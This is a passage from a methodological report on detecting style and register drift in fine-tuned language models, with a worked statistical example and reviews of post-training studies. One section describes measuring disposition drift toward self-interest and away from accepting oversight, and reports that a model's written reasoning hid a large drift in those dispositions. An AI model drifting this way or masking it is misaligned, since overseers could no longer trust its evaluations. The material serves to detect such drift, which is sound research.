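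The developer should also train each recipe with more than one random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and often the starting values of a LoRA correction, so the same recipe produces a slightly different model with each seed. With only one run per recipe, the developer can't distinguish an effect of the seed from an effect of the training data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had written down.

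Some features of style may vary less between seeds than accuracy does. In the same three runs, the median length of the written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the reasoning was always in Greek. But the share of answers that missed the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, so the developer has to check each feature separately.

Even with several seeds, a researcher can't tell whether the target property caused the change, because fine-tuning on almost any data changes a model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, and the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. If the training data had been bad advice, a researcher could easily have blamed the bad advice for the whole drop.

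The developer can deal with this problem by adding a control arm, in which the starting model is fine-tuned a second time with the same prompts, settings and amount of data, but with neutral targets. For the hospital, these would be accurate answers without added warmth. Han (2026) used this design with three seeds per arm in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. In reinforcement learning, which has no target answers to replace, the developer can train the control on random rewards, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did.

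All three training runs in *Consistency Is Not Validity* rewarded good arguments, so they don't show how the same amount of reinforcement learning with an unrelated reward would have affected the model's register. The paper also measures register change from the model's first pass through the dilemmas to its second, rather than from the starting model, so its figures omit any change that happened before the model first reached a given dilemma.

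### Replies of different lengths

Warm and neutral targets usually differ in other ways besides warmth, and length is the most troublesome. Using rates per 1,000 words doesn't remove its effect. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry you're unwell, and I hope you feel better soon" uses "you" twice before the medical advice begins. Those two uses amount to 20 per 1,000 words in a 100-word reply but only four in a 500-word reply.

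The type/token ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words repeat. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of presentation in a French chatbot arena, therefore adds a version that calculates the ratio within a moving window of 50 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos corrected three measures of repetitive text for length, but all three still correlated strongly with it. They now redefine or drop any measure whose correlation with length is 0.6 or more.

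One remedy is to **truncate** all the replies to the same length, as Nieth and colleagues do. This is simple and works well when the replies have similar structures. But a short reply keeps its ending while a long one loses it. If the assistant puts its warnings last, truncation can remove "you must not drink alcohol" from the long replies and leave it in the short ones. The developer would then see a difference in necessity modals caused by the truncation. Han saw a similar effect when cutting long answers down to make short training targets, as the share containing a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%.

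**Statistical adjustment** keeps the whole reply. The developer fits a regression that predicts the score from the model and the reply's length, then estimates the part due to the model. However, the training also affects length. If the warm assistant has stopped listing every side effect, its replies are shorter and less dense with nouns. The regression may attribute the lower noun density to length, although the training caused both changes.

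In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, necessity modals rose by 1.01 SD, but by only 0.26 SD after adjustment for length. The adjusted figure may be too low. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the stance words their reward favoured tended to occur in longer answers, and they think the new register partly caused the extra length. If so, adjusting for length removes some of the change being measured. Han abandoned a similar adjustment after it reversed the sign of the effect.

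A better approach is to assign the length. The developer gives every model the same instruction, such as to write about 300 words, and repeats the test at two or three lengths. The developer then groups the replies by requested length rather than actual length, because training may also have changed how closely a model follows the length instruction. However, the instruction may push all the models towards a plainer style and so shrink the difference between them. The test also measures replies that users don't normally see.

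The hospital should therefore report both results. The difference at natural length is the one patients will notice, and the difference at an assigned length shows how much of it remains when the replies are equally long.

### The statistics

The analysis starts with one number per prompt. For prompt $i$, the developer averages the scores of each model's replies and subtracts:

$$d_i = \bar D_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar D_i^{\,\text{before}}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

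Here $\bar d$ is the mean change, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences, and SE is the standard error, which measures how much $\bar d$ would vary from one set of prompts to another. A 95% interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below $\bar d$ to 1.96 above it.

These **paired differences** cancel out the prompt's shared effect on both models' scores, such as the difference between a bedtime story and a dosage question. If the models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, pairing halves the variance of the comparison. Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces it further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which a paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive training checkpoints increased this to 3.5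 standard errors.

The **effect size** is $\bar d$ divided by the standard deviation of the starting model's scores. Using more prompts reduces the standard error but doesn't increase the effect.

A **bootstrap** gives an interval for almost any statistic, including an effect size, without a special formula. From 200 prompts, the software draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the statistic and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

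The software has to draw whole prompts, each with all its replies. Replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so drawing them one at a time would wrongly treat 1,000 replies as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. The software should also draw prompts together if they paraphrase the same question. Ignoring such groups can make a weak result look solid. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

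Testing many features creates another problem. If a developer tests 101 features at the 5% level, about five will look significant even if nothing has changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the **false-discovery rate**, which is the expected share of false alarms among the features that a test flags. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

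$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, often 5%. It then flags the features with the $k$ smallest p-values. With 101 features, a single change needs a p-value below about 0.0005, but if ten features all have p-values below 0.0049, all ten pass.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues combined this procedure with a bootstrap that resampled whole dilemmas. They found that 58 of their 101 features changed in the same direction in all three training runs. Many features rise and fall together, so these are not 58 independent findings. They also report that five of the six classic dimension scores changed consistently, but they do not report by how much.

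**Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, sums up the difference between two sets of texts in one number. Each text becomes a list of feature rates, standardized so that common features don't dominate. A function called a kernel then rates how similar two texts are, from 1 for identical lists down to almost 0 for very different ones:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a common choice is the median distance between texts. For $m$ texts $x_i$ from before training and $l$ texts $y_j$ from after it,

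$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{ml}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{l^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j)$$

The first and last terms are the average similarity within each set, and the middle term is twice the average similarity between the sets. If training has changed nothing, texts from different sets are about as similar as texts from the same set, and the result is close to zero. Like the distance that Richter and colleagues use, MMD can also detect changes that leave every average the same.

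This formula gives a value slightly above zero even for two samples from the same model, partly because it counts each text's similarity to itself, so it needs a baseline. Nieth and colleagues, who use MMD to compare models with human writers, calculate their baseline from repeated pairs of human samples. To detect drift, a developer can instead calculate the MMD between two sets of replies from the starting model, using the same bandwidth and number of texts as in the comparison with the fine-tuned model. A high MMD is a useful sign of drift, but it doesn't identify which features changed, so the separate scores are still needed.

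### A worked example

Suppose the hospital writes 200 prompts, 40 for each of five registers, and fine-tunes three models on warm answers and three on neutral ones. Every model answers every prompt five times. The starting model's replies have an SD of 8 points on Dimension 1, and the hospital decides in advance that a change of less than 2 points, or 0.25 SD, doesn't matter. All the numbers are invented. Each row below averages over the three runs.

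| Comparison on Dimension 1 | Mean change | 95% interval | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm minus starting model | +6.0 | 5.0 to 7.0 | 0.75 SD |
| Neutral minus starting model | +2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.25 SD |
| Warm minus neutral | +4.0 | 2.9 to 5.1 | 0.50 SD |
| Warm minus neutral, 300 words assigned | +1.6 | 0.5 to 2.7 | 0.20 SD |

The neutral answers alone raised the score by 2 points, perhaps because they contained fewer lists than the starting model's own replies. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 4 points attributable to the warm targets. The standard deviation of the 200 differences between the warm and neutral arms is 7.9, so the standard error is $7.9/\sqrt{200} = 0.56$ and the interval extends 1.1 points either way. The starting model's score cancels out when one arm is subtracted from the other, but the hospital still needs it, because otherwise a gap of 4 points could equally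 mean that the warm models had stayed the same and the neutral ones had become more formal.

The warm models also write less, about 280 words per reply compared with 450 in the neutral arm. When the hospital asks both for 300 words, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. Shorter replies could therefore account for most of the gap, though this doesn't prove they caused it. The remaining 1.6 points are statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. But the interval includes values above and below the 2-point limit, so the hospital can't yet say whether the remaining gap matters.

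These intervals account for variation between prompts but not between training runs. Suppose that at 300 words, the three warm models are 2.4, 3.0 and 3.9 points above the starting model, and the three neutral ones are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 points above it. The groups don't overlap, and a standard t-test on the six runs gives an interval of 0.3 to 2.9 points for the difference between their means. A permutation test, which assumes less, can't reach the 5% level here. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even groups that don't overlap give a two-sided p-value of 0.1. With four runs per group, the minimum would be 0.03.

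The hospital should also look at each register separately. With only 40 prompts, the interval for a single register would extend about 2.4 points either way, so the hospital could detect a 7-point jump on medicine questions but not a 1-point shift in bedtime stories.

A very large test can detect a change that is too small to matter. Suppose the hospital compares a milder version of the tuning with its control on 5,000 prompts and finds a gap of 0.3 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.5. The gap is clearly statistically significant, but it is only 0.04 SD, and the whole interval is far below the 2-point limit. Based on the reference figures in the previous section, one extra "might" in a 500-word reply adds about 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.3 points corresponds to about two extra uses of "might" in every five replies, which no patient would notice.

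### Calibrating the measurement

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing an object of known mass. Kaplan applies the same idea to an instrument that measures a model's disposition, his term for its stable tendencies to refuse dangerous requests, accept human oversight or pass up chances to gain resources for itself. Although the instrument does not measure register, much of the method carries over.

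The evaluation has three sets of questions. The sets on self-interest and oversight each contain 30 questions in six paraphrases, and the third contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model labels each reply as aligned or not. Kaplan tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers.

Every model answered every question twice to provide a measure of noise, since the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, as expected by chance. Readings of the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so models being compared should run on the same server.

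To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The model trained only on correct answers was the control.

The smallest drift that such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned first and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more. For the harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, since the labelling caused only 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness caused most of the rest.

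When the test detects no drift, Kaplan reports how large an undetected drift could be, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers differed from the control by 1.2 points on self-interest, and the bound on the drift was 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same model had drifted by 30 points. The first result was accurate only with reasoning on.

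A hospital could calibrate Dimension 1 in the same way. It would score two sets of replies from the starting model, then train that model on mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% warm answers to the same questions. If the score rises steadily with the share of warm answers, that is good evidence that those answers caused the change. In the worked example, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × 0.56, or about 1.6 points, and detecting a change of 0.8 points would take 800 prompts.

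Kaplan's figures can't be applied directly to register analysis, because they are percentages of aligned answers rather than points on a register dimension. The sources of error also differ, since a tagger normally gives the same counts each time it processes a text, so repeated scoring adds no noise.

Kaplan's results are also a reason not to rely on a single overall figure such as MMD. In a preliminary run, a score that combined seven kinds of disposition fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18. A developer whose model can reason should measure its register with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan found that reasoning hid a change of disposition, and it might also hide a change of style, though Kaplan did not test this.

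## How much does general post-training change register?

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, followed by preference training, in which the model learns from people's choices between replies, and other reinforcement learning. It uses far more data than narrow fine-tuning, such as a hospital might do to make its assistant warmer. If register measures did not detect even the effects of post-training, they would be no use for detecting those of narrow fine-tuning.

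After general post-training, some single features become several times as frequent, and most assistants differ from human writers on three of the six classic dimensions. But none of the studies in this section includes a control arm, so their evidence that register changes is stronger than their evidence about which part of the training changes it.

### Single features in base and instruct models

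For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts and film scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, had each write the next 500 words, and compared the results with the human author's second passage. They counted 66 of Biber's features but did not combine them into dimension scores. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from all six models.

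The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruct (post-trained) versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. All six are from 2024 and long out of date, so the exact rates are only of historical interest. The table gives the largest differences reported for GPT-4o.

| Feature | Example | Rate compared with human writers | Paired Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "Holding the rail, she climbed the stairs" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
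| Relative clauses with "that" as subject | "the pill that helped" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalizations | "treatment", "robustness" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "safe and effective" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

All four instruct models favoured these features, so their prose is packed with nouns even when they are continuing informal speech. GPT-4o also used passives without an agent, as in "the tablets were recalled", about half as often as people did.

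The table compares GPT-4o with human writers rather than with its own base model, which OpenAI has not released, so the figures do not measure drift. Llama 3 can be compared with its base models, which used the features at rates close to the human ones. Its instruct models moved away from those rates in much the same direction as GPT-4o. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which of seven sources a text came from, using only its features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same kind of model. Post-training therefore changed Llama's style more than a nearly ninefold increase in size did.

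Some of the differences between Llama's writing and human writing were present before post-training. All four versions, base and instruct, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people do, and used words such as "barely" and "nearly" less often. Someone who compared only the instruct models with human writers could have wrongly attributed both differences to instruction tuning.

One weakness of this comparison is that the instruct models were instructed to match the passage's style, tone and diction, while the base models received only the passage. Base models are also trained to continue text, and Nieth and colleagues object that such a set-up mainly tests what a model learned before post-training.

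*Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Reinhart's study, covers 467,985 texts by people and 11 models in eight genres. Instead of a human passage to continue, each model received little more than a title, such as that of a news story or a recipe. The models overused several of the same features, chat models more so than base models. When the researchers grouped the sources by similarity within each genre, human writing was often grouped with the base models. The models are even older, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and base and chat models still got differently worded prompts. But the two studies' set-ups differ so much that the continuation task is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Cohere's base and chat models were a notable exception because they stayed close together, so post-training doesn't have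 to change style much.

In this study, texts of the same genre from different sources were more alike than texts of different genres from the same source. A change in the mix of prompts could therefore easily obscure the effect of training. Decoding settings generally mattered less than the choice of model, although GPT-2, MPT and Mistral were partial exceptions.

The type/token ratio was the most useful single feature for separating human from machine text, even though the models' average was close to the human one. The distributions differed in shape, with human ratios clustered tightly around their average.

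### The six dimensions in English and Czech

Milička and colleagues scored 16 models on the six classic dimensions. They too asked the models to continue human texts, taken from BE21, a corpus of present-day British English. Most models moved towards the informational end of Dimension 1, explicit reference on Dimension 3 and less abstract prose on Dimension 5. Scores on Dimensions 2 (narrative) and 6 (on-line elaboration) hardly changed.

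The shifts on Dimensions 3 and 5 fit the counts of individual features. Nominalizations and paired phrases both raise Dimension 3, and a shortage of passives lowers Dimension 5. Dimension 2, Biber's narrative dimension, may look stable because two real changes cancel out. It includes present participial clauses, so a large increase in them should raise the score. But Nieth and colleagues found that nearly all their models used fewer past-tense verbs than people, which should lower it.

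The size of these shifts is hard to judge because the benchmark uses an unusual unit. Milička and colleagues divide a model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the same human texts. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same shift gets a higher figure in a larger corpus. The worst models in English have a shift of about 40 across all six dimensions combined. Corpora of BE21's type normally contain 500 texts. If all of them went into the calculation, 40 standard errors would be $40/\sqrt{500}$, or about 1.8 standard deviations of the ordinary difference between two halves of a text, which is still large but much less extreme than the figure of 40 suggests.

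The base model Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the first and second halves of the human texts. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, did very well on Dimension 3, where most other models failed, but shifted significantly on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, whose scores clustered around −30 on Dimension 1, compared with an average of about −15 for academic prose. A few broken replies like these can change an average substantially.

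Milička and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in two modes, as a text completer and as a chatbot. On Dimensions 1 and 2, the two modes differed mainly in fiction, while press and academic texts stayed relatively stable, so an average over all registers would dilute the change. This isn't a true comparison of base and instruct models, because both modes had been through preference training.

Changing the system prompt, without any training, had a surprisingly large effect. When the researchers replaced a short instruction to continue the text with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores resembled those of newer OpenAI models more than its own scores with the short prompt. Temperature had no systematic effect, though GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode did very well at a temperature of 1 and came second to last at 0.

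For Czech, the same researchers used a model with eight dimensions, derived from 137 features of Czech texts. The shifts were much larger than in English, and some systems moved on all eight dimensions. The systems' texts tended to be more cohesive, more general and more factual, and to address the reader less. The best overall result, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about as bad as the worst in English. Part of that gap may arise because a total over eight dimensions tends to exceed a total over six, and because the two corpora may differ in size. The Czech results also can't isolate the effect of post-training, because no true base model produced usable Czech. Still, they suggest that a developer who checks style only in English may miss larger problems in other languages.

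Nieth and colleagues tested seven instruct models, including Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. They did not test base models, so their study measures how far assistants are from human writing but can't show how much of that distance comes from post-training. Each model wrote conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports from a description of the situation. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), every model was farther from human writing than one human sample was from another. The upper limit for the distance between two human samples was about 0.0025 in all five registers.

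The Qwen models came closest to human text on conversation, stories and news, and Apertus on academic and how-to writing. Model size made little difference. Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only slightly.

The dimension scores in this study show why registers should be analyzed separately. On Dimension 1, every model wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones. On Dimension 2, six of the seven wrote academic introductions that were more narrative than human ones, while their stories fell on both sides of the human average.

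Nieth and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is partly responsible for the distance between model and human writing. Apertus, tuned on about four million examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than ten million, in every register except conversation. Their explanation is only a hypothesis because the two models differ in so many other ways. Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, in news articles from newer instruct models than in those from older base models. Their comparison has a similar problem, since the two groups differ in age as well as training.

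### A dissenting result

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that post-training is not the cause. The study counts 24 features, including headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", by matching strings of text in each model's 1,000 answers to 15 essay prompts. It does not use Biber's features or dimensions. A feature's amplification ratio is its rate in the answers divided by its rate in a large training corpus, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Mahapatra averages these ratios for each model.

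| Model pair | Base | Instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average change is +373%, but no pair differs significantly, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the divergence worse. The data do not support that conclusion, because four pairs this varied cannot rule out a large effect. On average, post-training multiplied the ratios by 2.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 17, based on a standard t-interval on the logarithm of each pair's change.

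The +373% average is no more reliable as evidence on the other side. It falls to 99% without OLMo, whose own figure depends mostly on markdown headers. OLMo's instruct model has a header ratio of about 2,097, which contributes 87 of the 104.6 points in its average. The ratio is this large because headers are very rare in OLMo's reference corpus, at about one in 2.4 million tokens. The model's output has less than one header per 1,000 tokens. Headers are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the corpus Mahapatra uses for most of the other models, so the same output measured against the Pile would have a header ratio of about 2.6.

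An average like this also makes statistical significance hard to reach. Mahapatra does not name the test behind the p-values, but it may have been a t-test across the 24 features. In that case, if one feature changes by $X$ and the other 23 stay the same, the mean change and its standard error are both $X/24$, so $t$ is exactly 1 and the p-value is about 0.33, however large $X$ is.

A deeper problem with using a whole training corpus as the baseline is that the corpus mixes many registers, while the answers are all expository essays. Semicolons are about six times as common in the Pile, which contains a lot of computer code, as in OLMo's corpus, so an essay may have fewer semicolons than the Pile simply because it isn't code. Mahapatra attributes much of the divergence to this kind of "context shift", which is a difference of register rather than drift. Comparing each feature directly between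 the base and instruct models would cancel out the baseline. Averaging the ratios first does not, because the average gives the most weight to the features that are rarest in the corpus. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model.

One part of the argument still holds, namely that base models are not a neutral starting point. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has the highest ratio for "delve into". Milička and colleagues point out that recent base models may have been trained on text from other language models, so they could already have some assistant habits before post-training.

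Mahapatra also proposes a remedy, entropy regularization, which rewards a model during training for spreading its probability over more tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} - \lambda H$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual loss, $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Mahapatra trained four small models from scratch and recommends $\lambda = 5.0$, mainly because its output was the most varied. But the average amplification ratio was 0.78 at that setting and 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.1$, so the weaker setting came closer to the corpus. Perplexity rose from 48 without regularization to 54 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 787 at $\lambda = 5.0$. A perplexity of 787 is what a model would get by choosing evenly among 787 tokens at every step, and such a model will naturally produce varied text. Its average ratio also hides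 errors in both directions, since "robust" was 4.6 times too frequent and parentheses never appeared. The experiment has little bearing on how to fine-tune an existing model.

### Instruction tuning or preference training?

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overuse of words such as "delve" to the stage of training in which models learn from human feedback. It describes the overuse as an accidental result of models making word choices that suit the workers who rate replies but not necessarily the people who later read them.

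Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, developed a measure that needs no hand-picked word list. They gave six pairs of base and instruct models the first halves of 42,000 medical abstracts and compared the continuations with the real second halves. For each word, let $H$, $B$ and $I$ be the shares of 50-word windows that contain it in the human, base and instruct texts. The shift is

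$$\min(I-H,\; I-B) \;-\; \max(0,\; B-H)$$

If a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows, the first term is 20 − 12 = 8 points and the second is 12 − 10 = 2, so the shift is 6 points. Averaged over the six families, the shift is 7.5 points for "furthermore" and 5.7 for "highlight". Base models overuse "suggest" by 9.6 points and instruct models by 9.3, so post-training can't be the cause of the overuse.

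Juzek and colleagues found that, over all words, the instruct models were closer to human writers than the base models in five of six families. For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alone, the order reversed in four. This qualifies the finding that instruct models write less like people, but the method may have put the base models at a disadvantage because it always took the most probable token. GPT-3.5 Turbo's completion mode did badly at this setting in Milička's benchmark.

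Juzek and colleagues call their measure a "preference shift", but it compares only the base model with the finished instruct model, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it. Comparing checkpoints, copies of a model saved after each stage, can separate the two. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked several versions of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, about 200 times each. The base model never chose "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and preference training and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit can form without being common in the data. This is just one word in one model, and two smaller models never produced it. But across the wider test of 96 prompts, supervised fine-tuning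 produced most of the change in every pipeline with intermediate checkpoints.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a similar sequence with 25 measures of content and form. They compared the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Many differences in layout and in stock openings and closings were already pronounced after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the models differed even more in their headers, openings and closings, but less in how densely they used lists. Because the study measured distances between the two models, it would miss any drift they shared. Fiction needs its own measures at each stage, which a later section covers.

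Other habits don't follow this pattern. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines an overused Mandarin construction, roughly "not X but Y". Human writers used it 0.9 times per 10,000 characters and commercial models 2.4 to 8.7 times. Ten of 12 open checkpoints, which included base, supervised and DPO models, stayed below 0.5. The ordinary recipes behind those models evidently don't produce the habit, so it probably comes from something particular to the commercial models. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), em dashes disappeared from Llama 3.1 8B after post-training, and markdown features fell from 28 to 5. This suggests that post-training doesn't always add formatting, though the test covered only ten essays per model and four em dashes in total.

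### From general to narrow training

Several-fold changes in single features are easy to detect, and a few hundred prompts should be enough to detect them after narrow fine-tuning too. But narrow fine-tuning usually uses far fewer examples than general post-training. OLMo's 2.15 million supervised examples are over 350 times as many as the 6,000 medical questions that Kaplan used to create drift of known strength. The hospital therefore can't use studies of general post-training to estimate how large its drift is likely to be.

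The hospital can't predict the direction of the change from general post-training results either. An instruct model starts out with dense, noun-heavy prose. Training it on warm examples written by people may reduce the nominalizations and bring it closer to human writing, while training it on examples written by another chatbot may give it that chatbot's habits. Either change would count as drift if the hospital had not asked for it, even if it made the prose more human.

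Small shifts may be easier to find in newer models. Qiu and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to 2026 and found that repeated replies from the same model had become more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. With less variation between replies, the same absolute change gives a larger effect size.

There is some evidence that a single, simple training target can affect grammar. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with a penalty that applied only to length. The model came to prefer some of the denser constructions that make machine-written text hard to read. These constructions save words by packing more into each clause. In "the bug bites when the server restarts", for example, "bites" replaces "causes an issue".

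## What changes when a model is tuned for one property?

The clearest evidence that a single training target can change a model's grammar comes from a Gemma model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained to argue well about moral dilemmas. As training went on, the model used "must" and "should" far more often, gave fewer reasons with "because" and wrote shorter sentences. By the end, its answers were also more than a third longer, even though the reward penalized length.

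These findings concern single register features. No study found so far reports how far a model's score on each of Biber's six dimensions moved after narrow tuning. Nieth and colleagues and Milička and colleagues compare finished models with human writing, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues calculated the six scores but published only how many changed.

### A tournament of arguments

The DeepMind researchers hoped that a model that argued better would also make better moral judgements. To build a set of moral dilemmas, they had a larger Gemma model extract 185 conflicts from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and restate each one in formal logic. They then used a solver to keep only the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, one each for a resolution under Kantian ethics, utilitarianism,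 virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory, for a total of 780 prompts.

The starting model was an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters. It produced eight answers to every prompt, reasoning in writing before each one. The same model then judged the answers, comparing each of the 28 possible pairs in both orders, which took 56 judgements per prompt. A pair counted as a tie if the model's choice depended on the order.

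The judge's instructions listed 15 qualities of a good argument, such as premises that support the conclusion, a tone that suits the issue and rebuttals of likely objections. Only the judge's overall verdict affected the reward. The instructions also told the judge to disregard length and writing style, except where one of the 15 qualities required otherwise. The training therefore did not target a new style, although the prompts asked for a clear recommendation, which made some extra firmness part of the task.

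A statistical model turned the wins, losses and ties into a strength $s_i$ for each answer. It assumes that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

where $\nu$ is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. With $\nu = 1.5$, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie in the other 20%. The reward subtracts a length penalty from the strength, and the advantage $A_i$ compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven:

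$$r_i = s_i - 0.30\,\frac{|y_i|-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight lengths. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A KL penalty with a small weight (0.02) kept the model near its starting point.

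The main run applied the reward only to the answer and masked the written reasoning, so that training would not directly shape how the model thinks. A second run differed only in applying the reward to the reasoning as well, and a third only in replacing the novels with dilemmas that another model had made up. Every run made two passes through its prompts, which in the main run took 48 steps of 32 prompts each and about 86,000 judgements.

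The judge was reasonably good. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments rated by crowdworkers, it agreed with the crowdworkers 78.5% of the time when its choice didn't depend on the order of the arguments. A judge about seven times as large reached 80.4%. However, the small judge left a third of the pairs undecided, and nobody checked its choices on the trained model's own arguments against human opinion.

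### How the prose changed

The 101 features are Biber's 67 and 34 others, which cover layout, sentence structure, connectives and a few things other than register, such as how similar the eight answers are to each other. Thirty-three of Biber's features (49%) changed in the same direction in all three runs, compared with 25 of the others (74%), including five of the six layout features. A developer using only Biber's features would have detected a change but missed the new layout.

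The table gives the smallest and largest change across the five ethical frameworks in the main run.

| Feature | Change from first to second pass |
|---|---|
| "Must", "should" | +24% to +49% |
| Time adverbials | +57% to +94% |
| "Not" | +19% to +55% |
| "Can", "may", "might" | −13% to +27% |
| "Because" | −29% to −2% |
| "Though", "although" | −39% to −11% |
| Bullet items | +4% to +50% |
| Headings | −16% to −8% |
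| Sentence length | −8% to −5% |

The model's first-pass output included an argument that a thing of dignity has unconditional worth "because it is a rational agent", while its second-pass output included the statement "we must move beyond sentimentality". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe this as a shift from justifying a claim to deriving an obligation, and call the result a "prescriptive register".

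Necessity modals rose by 1.01 SD, while the share of subordinate clauses fell by 0.72 SD as the model joined more clauses with words like "and". The deepest level of nesting in a sentence fell by 0.18 SD even after adjustment for sentence length, so shorter sentences don't fully explain the simpler structure.

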